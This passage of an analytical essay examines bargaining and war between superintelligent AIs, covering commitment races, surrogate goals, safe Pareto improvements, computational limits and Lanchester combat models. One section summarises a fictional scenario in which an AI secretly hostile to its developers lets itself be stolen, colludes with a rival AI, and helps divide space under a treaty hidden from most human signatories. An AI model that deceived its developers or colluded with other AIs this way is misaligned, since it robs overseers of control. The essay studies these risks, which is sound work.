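This makes a settlement possible in the two-period example, but only if B's commitment still binds it after it becomes the stronger side. Kalai and colleagues describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. They prove what agents could achieve with such devices, but don't explain how an agent could build one that it can't later remove.

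### A fictional treaty between AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how rival AIs might solve this problem. In the scenario, an American AI called Agent-4 is secretly hostile to its developers and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI, then joins forces with Agent-4. They form a joint organisation, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working throughout the Chinese company. Neither can seize power alone, though each would betray the other if it could.

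This arrangement isn't enough when the two hostile AIs later negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to humans. Elara-3 is improving quickly and may soon be able to defeat them easily, so they have the same reason to attack early as A does in the two-period example. But they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer a deal instead. Deep-2, Deep-1's successor, gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the other quarter and Earth. The hostile AIs get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 dislikes risk and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

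The three AIs design a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and it will run on most of the world's AI chips. An earlier scenario from the same group, *AI 2027*, ends in a similar way. Making chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year, so the AIs need another way to stop each other from cheating until then. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. Most of the human leaders who sign the treaty don't know that it also divides up space.

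The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a deal would work. AI Futures Project also thinks the deal could plausibly break down and lead to world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The scenario is still useful because it includes the period before the successor is ready, which Dai's argument leaves out. A declining agent will wait for a joint successor only if something stops its rival from growing too strong in the meantime.

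### What could go wrong with a joint successor?

Watching an AI being built isn't enough to know what goals it will have. In the scenario, even superhuman AIs aren't entirely sure that they have built the deal into Consensus-1. This doubt could prevent a merger. In the two-period example, A would get 160 units from the successor and 150 from war. If a faulty successor would leave A with nothing, A should refuse to merge if it puts the chance of this above about 6%. B, which would get 40 units instead of 30, could accept a risk of up to 25%.

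A merger also takes away each side's ability to defend itself. If A absorbed B and promised to compensate it, A could take the compensation back once B was gone. A joint successor avoids this problem only if neither side has kept a hidden army or a secret way to control the successor.

One answer is to hand over resources in stages. Suppose A and B are equally strong and have agreed to share 100 units equally. War would cost each 10 units, so B will cheat only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If A gave up its whole army first, B would certainly attack. But suppose each has ten batches of weapons, they take turns giving up one at a time, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons the two still hold. After A gives up its first batch, B has ten of the remaining 19 and a 53% chance of winning, so it gives up a batch too.

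Staged transfers stop working near the end. When each side has two batches left and A gives up one, B has a 67% chance of winning and will attack. A would therefore refuse to continue unless the successor already had the weapons from earlier stages and would use them to defend A. So the successor has to be trustworthy and hard to capture well before the handover is complete. Staged transfers also take time, and they don't help if most of a side's power comes from one weapon that it can't hand over in parts.

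The remaining problem is that an agent may contain factions with different interests. In Powell's model of a divided state, the faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the state as a whole, because winning would help the faction stay in power.

For example, suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units in dispute. If A were a single agent, it would accept any settlement worth at least 56 units, and B would give up as much as 76. But suppose the faction that controls A gets 90% of whatever A has while it stays in power and 10% if it loses power. It has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and an 80% chance after a victory. The faction expects about 41 units from war, and A would have to get about 83 units in a settlement for the faction to expect the same. B won't offer that much, so they fight.

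A superintelligence made of many copies or separately trained parts could have the same problem, and so could one formed by a merger. The combined organisation that Agent-4 and Deep-1 set up is an alliance of two factions, and it lasts only while neither can take over alone.

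## What if each side insists on a different settlement?

Even if A and B have no secrets from each other and can make unbreakable promises, they still have to choose a settlement, and each would prefer a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AGI conflict argues that no amount of openness or ability to make promises removes this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

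### Why doesn't rationality pick one division?

The mathematician John Nash studied a simple version of this problem in the 1950s. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 units at the same time. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose B demands 40. A should then demand 60, because asking for less would waste some units and asking for more would get it nothing. Likewise, if A demands 60, B should demand 40. So 60–40 is an equilibrium, and so is every other split that adds up to exactly 100 units, such as 50–50 or 99–1. Rationality alone doesn't determine which of these splits the players should aim for.

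Rubinstein's bargaining model leads to a single division, but only because its rules specify who makes the first offer and what happens after a refusal. Two superintelligences that meet in space have no such rules, and each would want rules that favour it.

Rational players can also guess wrong. Suppose each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will demand 40 and a 10% chance that it will demand 50. Each then expects an average of 54 units from demanding 60 and only 50 from demanding 50, so both demand 60 and get nothing.

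They could still run into this problem if each demanded only what is fair, because there are several reasonable standards of fairness. Suppose A could use all 100 units of the reserve, while B has room to store only two thirds of it.

- The Nash bargaining solution chooses the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. This is 50–50, since 50 × 50 is more than 60 × 40.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. This is 60–40, which gives A 60% of 100 units and B 60% of 66.7.

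If A follows the second standard and B follows the first, A demands 60, B demands 50, and both get nothing, even though neither is being greedy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AIs from different developers could end up with different standards like these. It cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which the average offer from Western university students was usually 42–48% of the money, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Two AIs could try to agree on a standard first, but each standard favours one of them, so they would face the same kind of bargaining problem again, which the article calls "incompatibility problems all the way down". According to the article, many AIs may be reasonable enough to work out a standard together, but there is no guarantee that training will produce such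 AIs.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may try to bind themselves as early as possible. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A could study B before making a demand. But if A learns that B has irrevocably demanded 70 units, A can do no better than take 30.
2. B can foresee this, so B has a reason to bind itself to 70.
3. A can protect itself by binding itself to 60, say, before it looks at B. If B then looks at A, B has to settle for 40.
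4. B can reason in the same way. If both bind themselves before looking, they may make incompatible commitments, and neither can back down.

"Early" here refers to what an agent knows, not when it acts. An agent that binds itself a million years after its rival still doesn't have to give way, as long as it hasn't yet learned what the rival did.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

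Kokotajlo argues that an AGI might not choose a better commitment even if it saw the problem coming. Thinking for longer improves a commitment, but it also increases the risk of learning about a rival's commitment first, so an agent may bind itself while it still understands very little. People rarely end up in fights like this, but they can't rewrite their own code to make a threat permanent. The argument is about agents that care only about the future consequences of their choices, and so make threats or give in whenever doing so benefits them. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem.

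In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda with a similar example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose verification takes a minute. If the AIs acted at random moments within an hour, they would lock in incompatible demands only about 3% of the time. But each wants to go first, so both may well act in the first minute.

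A could instead promise to withdraw its demand if B has made an incompatible one. But B could exploit this by demanding more, so A may prefer an unconditional demand. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that such collisions can happen even when agents can read each other's code. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

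| Time slot | Value to the first side | Value to the second side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each side thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on its own favourite slot and gives way only to a program that never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way, so both sides submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

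Openness could even encourage such behaviour by making aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as Macé and colleagues (2024) note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Hammond and colleagues add that people may hand such decisions to AI to make their commitments more credible, as with automated nuclear threats.

### Can foresight be a handicap?

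*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams, 1983) discusses games in which a player does worse because it can predict its opponent. Suppose A and B are playing Chicken, A can foresee whether B will swerve, and B knows this. B decides to drive on. A foresees this, and its best choice is then to swerve, which gives B its favourite result.

There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that six of them, including Chicken, have this property. The paradox depends on B knowing about A's ability, so A would do better to hide it.

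This complicates the idea that better prediction leads to peace. The drivers don't crash, but A loses. A could avoid losing by throwing out its steering wheel before it looks at B, but if B does the same, they crash.

As a way out, Brams suggests letting the players respond to each other with further moves after their initial choices. That doesn't help once a player has made its choice irrevocable. Being able to foresee each other's choices doesn't help the players much either, because two perfect predictions are consistent with A swerving and B driving on, and also with the reverse.

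### Turning down unfair offers some of the time

Suppose A and B play the ultimatum game for 100 units, with A making the offer. If B will accept any offer, A will offer it almost nothing. But if B refuses anything below what it considers fair, it will get nothing from a rival whose idea of a fair offer is even one unit lower.

A reference page titled *ultimatum game* describes a compromise suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. B should accept an unfair offer from A with a probability just low enough that A would do better by making a fair one. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, B thinks that 50 each is fair, and A tries to keep 70. B then accepts with a probability just under 5/7, so A gets slightly less than 70 × 5/7 = 50 units on average. B still gets 30 units about 71% of the time.

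With this rule, agents that honestly disagree can usually still make a deal. If A tries to keep 51 units, B accepts about 98% of the time, and if A tries to keep 60, B accepts about 83% of the time. People seem to be harsher. In one experiment on splitting $10, only 45% of responders accepted an offer of $3, while under Yudkowsky's rule they would accept it about 71% of the time.

An earlier version of the idea didn't involve chance. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed accepting less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair deal. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks 60–40 is fair and B thinks 50–50 is, A gets 50 and B gets 40, which wastes 10 units. A one-in-six chance of getting nothing would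 waste more on average. But under Armstrong's rule, A's claims affect only B's share, so A could reduce that share out of spite without losing anything.

Random refusal is more dangerous when the alternative to a deal is a war that one side could win. In the original contest over the reserve, A expects to net 60 units from fighting. If B thinks a 70–30 split in A's favor is fair and A demands 78, B has to refuse about 44% of the time to remove A's gain from demanding the extra 8 units, and each refusal means war. If refusal left A with nothing, refusing about 10% of the time would be enough.

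The rule also deters only agents that take B's response into account. If A locked itself into demanding 70 units long ago because it expected most rivals to give in, B's refusals can't change A's demand, and more than a quarter of the time both get nothing. According to *ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution for two agents that can both lock themselves into demands.

### Giving threats a harmless target

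Other remedies are meant to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. One is to give an AI agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing the risk of extreme future suffering, described the idea in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed. To give Alice a reason to switch, Bob can make his agent slightly less likely to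 give in to the original threat. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. A method with three steps did much better:

1. The model checks whether someone is threatening to burn money.
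2. If so, it translates the threat into an ordinary one, such as a threat to run hostile adverts.
3. In a separate conversation that contains only the translated threat, the model decides whether to give in.

In the third step, the model can't dismiss the threat as harmless, because it has no information about the original. Training a model to treat both threats alike worked about as well but had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for some other reason, this training changed the model's choices by about 9%, while the three-step method changed them by at most 1–5%, depending on the model.

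These experiments show that an AI can respond to a harmless threat as if it were a real one, but not that anyone making threats would believe this and switch to harmless ones. The models could also do nothing except give in or refuse. A real target might defend itself, and it's unclear what the equivalent defence would be against a threat to burn money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe if this is guaranteed however the agents would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim the desert or to hold back.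 Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Bobbesia claims the desert | Bobbesia holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aliceland claims the desert | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can make this game safer without deciding who should get the desert:

1. Both forbid their commissions to raise an army. A commission can still claim the desert, but only by sending the country's leader there unarmed.
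2. Both reward their commissions as if two rival claims were still worth −3 to each country.
3. The commissions now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices.
4. If both claim the desert, there is no war, and the result is actually worth 1 to each country.

Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones. Otherwise, a country that secretly kept its army could invade.

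In the equilibrium where both commissions use the same strategy, each claims the desert a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, the countries would have fought one time in 16, and each would have had an average payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the change helps whenever there would have been a war and makes no difference otherwise.

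Two AIs could do something similar by agreeing to abide by a simulated war if their talks fail. Or they could agree to fight less destructively. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, one AI demands half of the control over a successor AI, while the other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if it didn't get it. Each keeps its demand, but they agree that if they can't settle, they will fight for control without the device. This would prevent the worst outcome, but the fight could still be long.

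Some of these arrangements may not require the agents to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check by observing what happened. One type is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions.

### Would they agree on a remedy?

Aliceland and Bobbesia may disagree about which improvement to adopt. They could agree that Aliceland gets the desert whenever both claim it, instead of treating two claims as a tie. Aliceland would then get 2 and Bobbesia 0, which both prefer to −3. Bobbesia would suggest the reverse. If each insists on its own version, they are again in a demand game.

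DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each side submits a program that bargains as it normally would and, if this fails, announces other results it would accept. They prove that each side can include enough of these fallback results to guarantee both sides at least what each would get from its worst efficient outcome, and still do at least as well as it would without them. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each side, so the assistants would at least meet in slot 3. The proof assumes that the two sides submit their programs independently, can read each other's code and are certain that the other won't punish them for offering a fallback.

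This guarantee is valuable when a fight would be worse than surrender, as in a nuclear war. It doesn't help A and B in the contest over the reserve, because the least that B could get from an efficient division is zero, which is less than the 20 units it expects from a war.

Making conflict less harmful could also encourage agents to demand more. In Chicken, drivers who expected only a simulated crash might hardly ever swerve. An agent should therefore accept a safe Pareto improvement only if its rival won't respond with higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda explains that it is hard to define what counts as such a response. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse.

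Oesterheld also objects that although a safe Pareto improvement is better than some default way of bargaining, it isn't necessarily better than every alternative. The agenda calls this the "justification gap". For example, Aliceland might accept that the new instructions are better than letting its commission play the original game, but still prefer to announce that it will never hold back.

According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this isn't certain enough to rely on. Their developers might rule out such improvements by accident. For example, a sensible-sounding rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed all the humans.

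### Would better reasoners agree sooner or bind themselves sooner?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligences have no need to rush. An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate its rival until it has chosen. It can then choose a moderate demand and a moderate punishment for rivals that ask for too much. In the post's example, two agents that each claim 51% of a pie still end up with 47% each, so they lose little by disagreeing.

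Four days later, the author conceded that the argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent would benefit from making an exception for rivals that bound themselves without knowing about the exception, because giving in to them wouldn't encourage them. But if agents make this exception, an agent that binds itself early and without much thought may win after all.

An agent gains from racing to commit only if it expects its rival to give in often enough. If A could get 50 units by making a fair offer, it gains by binding itself to demand 70 only if it thinks its rival will give in more than 5/7 of the time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the rival gives in slightly less often than that, so two agents that know they both follow the rule have no reason to race. Good reasoners should also find it easier to discover remedies like safe Pareto improvements.

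However, knowing more can make agreement harder. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that today's developers may find it easier to agree on a standard of fairness than their AIs will, because the developers can't yet tell whom each standard would favour. Superintelligences that could calculate this exactly would have more reason to hold out for the standard they prefer.

Better reasoners would probably agree sooner if they met before either had committed itself to a demand. The greater danger is that less capable AIs learn to make permanent commitments before they understand which ones are wise. Becoming superintelligent later wouldn't free them from those commitments. Two such agents could have to fight over their old demands even if both recognised that the demands were a mistake.

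## How do limits on computation and physical action lengthen a contest?

The AI researcher Kurt Konolige opens *Belief and Incompleteness* with a conversation between two programs that are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules. The second says it does, and the first concludes that it must also know whether White can force a win. The second agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play, although neither knows who would have won.

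Zermelo's theorem guarantees that the rules determine the result, but an agent can know the rules without having worked out the result. Konolige explains that the programs are built on a mistaken assumption, which philosophers call logical omniscience, that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that studying how much time and memory problems take to solve gives new insight into this assumption. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it may know every fact about a war and still not know who would win.

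### How hard is it to work out who wins?

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so they look at chess on boards of every size. In the version that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied in 1981, each side still has one king, but the number of other pieces grows with the board. *Playing Games with Algorithms* points out that the task is to decide who wins from any position, not just the usual starting position.

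Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that this task is EXPTIME-complete. This means two things:

- A computer can do it by brute force in exponential time, which means that the number of steps is at most 2 raised to some fixed power of the problem's size.
- Anyone with a fast method for it could use that method to solve every other exponential-time problem quickly too.

*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof of the second part. The proof starts from a game known to be this hard. Two players take turns switching one of their own variables between true and false, and logical formulas determine who loses. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein designed chess positions in which small groups of pieces work as the switches. White has a forced win in such a position exactly when the first player has a forced win in the game with variables.

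Some exponential-time problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so generalised chess has none either. The number of steps needed to solve it has to grow faster than any fixed power of the board's size. For example, when *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Much simpler games can be just as hard. In *Fundamentals of Computing*, Levin (2020) describes one whose pieces fill a single row, one side's on the left and the other's on the right. Only the two pieces that meet at the border can fight, and a short table of rules limits which piece can replace the loser. Levin shows that no method solves this game in less than exponential time.

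None of this shows how hard it is to solve chess on the ordinary board. A very short program that just prints "White wins", "Black wins" or "draw" can give the right answer for the starting position, but nobody has proved which of the three is right. Checkers is also EXPTIME-complete on larger boards if no rule forces a draw when neither side makes progress, yet Schaeffer's team solved it on the ordinary board. The hard chess positions also might not come up in real games. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's remark that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions".

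A large number of possible moves doesn't by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel gave the example of Nim, which has a very easy winning strategy even though a moderately large game of it has more possible moves than chess.

The rule for ending a game affects how hard it is to predict. According to Bläser and Czerner, generalised chess becomes PSPACE-complete if a long enough stretch without progress counts as a draw. That is probably easier than the game without this rule, and a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the board. If the rules instead forbid repeating any earlier position, the game has to end, but it becomes harder than with neither rule because the players have to keep track of everything that has happened so far. Wars don't automatically end after a long stretch without progress, and what has already happened in a war often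 affects what the sides can do next.

The theorem suggests that being smarter might help less than people expect in a war between superintelligences, though it doesn't apply directly to one. Suppose the work of forecasting a war doubled with each additional weapon system. An agent with a thousand times more computing power could then account for only ten more systems, and an agent that powerful would probably have far more than ten extra systems. Some forecasts are still easy, just as a chess player with an extra queen and no weaknesses can tell who is winning without searching every line of play.

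### What if the agents haven't finished calculating?

An agent can assign a probability to the result of a calculation it hasn't done. If you don't know the trillionth digit of pi, it makes sense to give a 10% chance that it is a 7, even though the digit isn't random. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about chess. The rules fully determine which games are possible, but no player can work out all the consequences, not even Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human.

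A and B can settle under this kind of uncertainty, just as they can under uncertainty about luck. If both think there is a 70% chance that a full calculation would show A winning, they can agree to a 70–30 split without doing the calculation.

However, they may not agree on the 70%. Two agents with the same facts and the same prior probabilities can reach different conclusions if either hasn't worked out everything that follows from those facts. Bounded agents may explore different plans or stop at different points. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that have finished this reasoning.

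The result of a calculation can also be private information, and inspectors counting A's weapons wouldn't find it. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning a war at 50% and are about to split 100 units equally. A war would use up 10 units on each side. A asks for a day's delay and secretly works out who would win. If A would win, it can refuse the split and get 90 units by fighting. If B would win, A signs and gets 50. A therefore gets 70 units on average instead of 50, as long as B doesn't realise what A is doing.

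B has the same reason to stall. If B suspects that A has done the calculation, it should infer from A's willingness to sign that A would lose, and withdraw the offer. Settling before either side has calculated anything would be safer, as when the card players split the pot before A draws. But neither agent can easily check whether the other has already started calculating.

### Can two agents predict each other?

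Suppose A and B think equally fast, and A predicts B's next move by running an exact copy of B's thinking before choosing a reply. A then needs more time than B. If B predicts A the same way, B needs more time than A, which is a contradiction. So at least one of them has to move before finishing its simulation, or both simulations go on forever.

If A thinks a thousand times faster than B, it may be able to finish in time, but then B can't predict A. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this more generally. When a problem is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. (A commenter objects that a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That's true, but the game would be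 over long before the person finished.)

The weaker agent may still be able to predict who will win. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about the chess engine Stockfish, which we can expect to beat us even though we can't predict its moves. So a much weaker agent doesn't need to foresee how it would lose to see that it should accept a deal. Two equally capable agents can't predict the winner this way, because neither has a good reason to expect the other to win.

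### Why do almost certain draws take years?

Correspondence chess is probably the closest that people have come to perfect play in a game that nobody has solved. Players can think about a move for days or weeks, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use computers. Draws have become much more common in its world championship finals, as figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, show:

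| Final | Years | Games drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how eventful recent finals were. All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. In the 32nd, one player forfeited nearly all his games and another seems to have entered the wrong move by accident. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports only one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

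The finals still last for years, and the 33rd took almost two years and nine months. One reason is the generous time limit. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists 50 days for every ten moves, plus 45 days of leave a year. If both players used all five days for each move, a game of 119 moves would take more than three years even without leave. But players can move faster, and two who expect a draw could agree to one much earlier.

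Correspondence chess players play on because their opponent might make a mistake. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a 119-move draw from the same final in which he needed to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward. By his count, it took 37 moves to get the pawn to the square he wanted. He thought he could force it to advance again, but the fifty-move rule would have let his opponent claim a draw first.

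Some games last even longer. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports on a tournament in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The final began in August 2022 and had a deadline in January 2025, but the organisers let one unfinished game continue, and the event ended in June 2026.

These finals show that players can be almost certain of a result and still take years to reach it. They aren't good evidence that superintelligences would fight long wars, because superintelligences at war would have a stronger reason to stop than these players. A war keeps destroying things, whereas a keen correspondence player loses little by playing on and may win a world title if an opponent makes a mistake.

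### Is superhuman play close to perfect?

Two players who use similar chess programs might also draw because neither program sees the other's mistakes. Researchers have found mistakes like this in Go programs that easily beat the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses.

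A program trained to attack the Go program KataGo beat it in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. The attacker isn't good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. Human experts have learned the same trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

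More search helps the Go program KataGo against the attacker, but not enough for it to win most games. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits, but it lost 72% of its games against the attacker even with ten million.

These experiments also show how much computation exact prediction takes. Predicting KataGo's replies perfectly would have multiplied the attacker's computation by KataGo's entire search budget. The standard version of the attacker instead predicted replies using KataGo's neural network without any search, which took far less computation and was still accurate enough for the attacker to win.

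Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether KataGo could be defended. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. In both cases, newly trained attackers found a way through:

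| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

Most of these attacks were new versions of the ring trick. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

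Using a different type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. *Vision transformer* explains that KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used the same broad type, so the researchers trained a Go program with another type, but that program lost to the same kind of attack.

But the defences worked better when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. *Iterated adversarial training* describes another attacker whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender went from 512 visits to 4,096.

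These results make it harder to forecast a contest by comparing the two sides' capabilities. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker. The results also give a weaker agent a reason to fight on. In the contest over the reserve, B should fight if it has more than a 10% chance of exploiting a mistake by A, and these attackers succeeded far more often than that. However, B would probably need a copy of A to practise on, and the real A could change its strategy after its first defeat.

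### How long does a battle last?

Even if two agents could calculate everything, they would still have to move and destroy things in the physical world. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat in 1914. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) derives the model's best-known result, the square law.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units each side has left, and suppose each unit destroys *k* enemy units per day. Then

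d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*.

1. *A*² changes at a rate of 2*A* × (−*kB*) = −2*kAB*.
2. *B*² changes at a rate of 2*B* × (−*kA*), which is also −2*kAB*.
3. So *A*² − *B*² stays the same throughout the battle.

For example, if 200 units fight 100, the difference between the squares is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. When the smaller force is gone, the larger one has √30,000, or about 173 units left, so it has lost only about 27. If the two sides' units aren't equally good, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units.

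The same equations show how long the battle lasts. The total, *A* + *B*, shrinks at a rate *k*, while the gap, *A* − *B*, grows at the same rate. The battle ends when the two are equal, because *B* is then zero. This takes

*t* = (1/2*k*) × ln[(*A*₀ + *B*₀)/(*A*₀ − *B*₀)],

where *A*₀ and *B*₀ are the starting numbers. If each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per day, the results are:

| Starting forces | Length of the battle | Winner's remaining units |
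| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 against 100 | 1 day | 995 |
| 200 against 100 | 5.5 days | 173 |
| 110 against 100 | 15 days | 46 |
| 101 against 100 | 27 days | 14 |
| 100 against 100 | Never ends | No winner |

*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the solution for an exactly even match, in which both forces shrink forever without reaching zero, but each side here would be down to its last unit after about 46 days. Making A's lead ten times smaller adds less than two weeks, so the match has to be extremely close for a battle to last much longer than the others in the table.

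The square law applies when both sides can aim and concentrate their fire. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) contrasts it with Lanchester's linear law, which describes a series of one-on-one duels, as in ancient warfare. Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness times numbers. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that a small increase in numbers can easily make up for a lack of skill under the square law, but not under the linear law. If a clever agent has a third as many units as its rival, its units must be three times as effective to break even in duels, but nine times as effective when both sides can concentrate their fire.

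### Factories, distance and head starts

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that Lanchester's model describes two isolated forces without reinforcements. Factories can make a war much longer. Suppose each side in the battle of 101 units against 100 also builds 10 new units a day. At first, production almost exactly replaces the losses. A's small advantage still grows, but A now needs 53 days instead of 27 to wipe out B's forces. B can also keep sending out new units until A captures or destroys B's factories. If both sides start with 100 units, neither ever gains an advantage.

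Distance also lengthens a contest. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, however clever the agent that launched it. An agent that thinks a million times faster than a human could do 57 years of human thinking in that half hour. The delay could help rivals settle, because they would have time to negotiate before the missile landed, provided that the attacker could still disable it.

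Negotiation between stars is also slow. Light takes more than four years to travel from the Sun to the nearest star, so an agent here would wait more than eight years for an answer to an offer sent there. Two agents on opposite sides of the Milky Way would wait about 200,000 years for each reply. In Rubinstein's model, the second agent would accept the first offer, but that offer would still take about 100,000 years to arrive.

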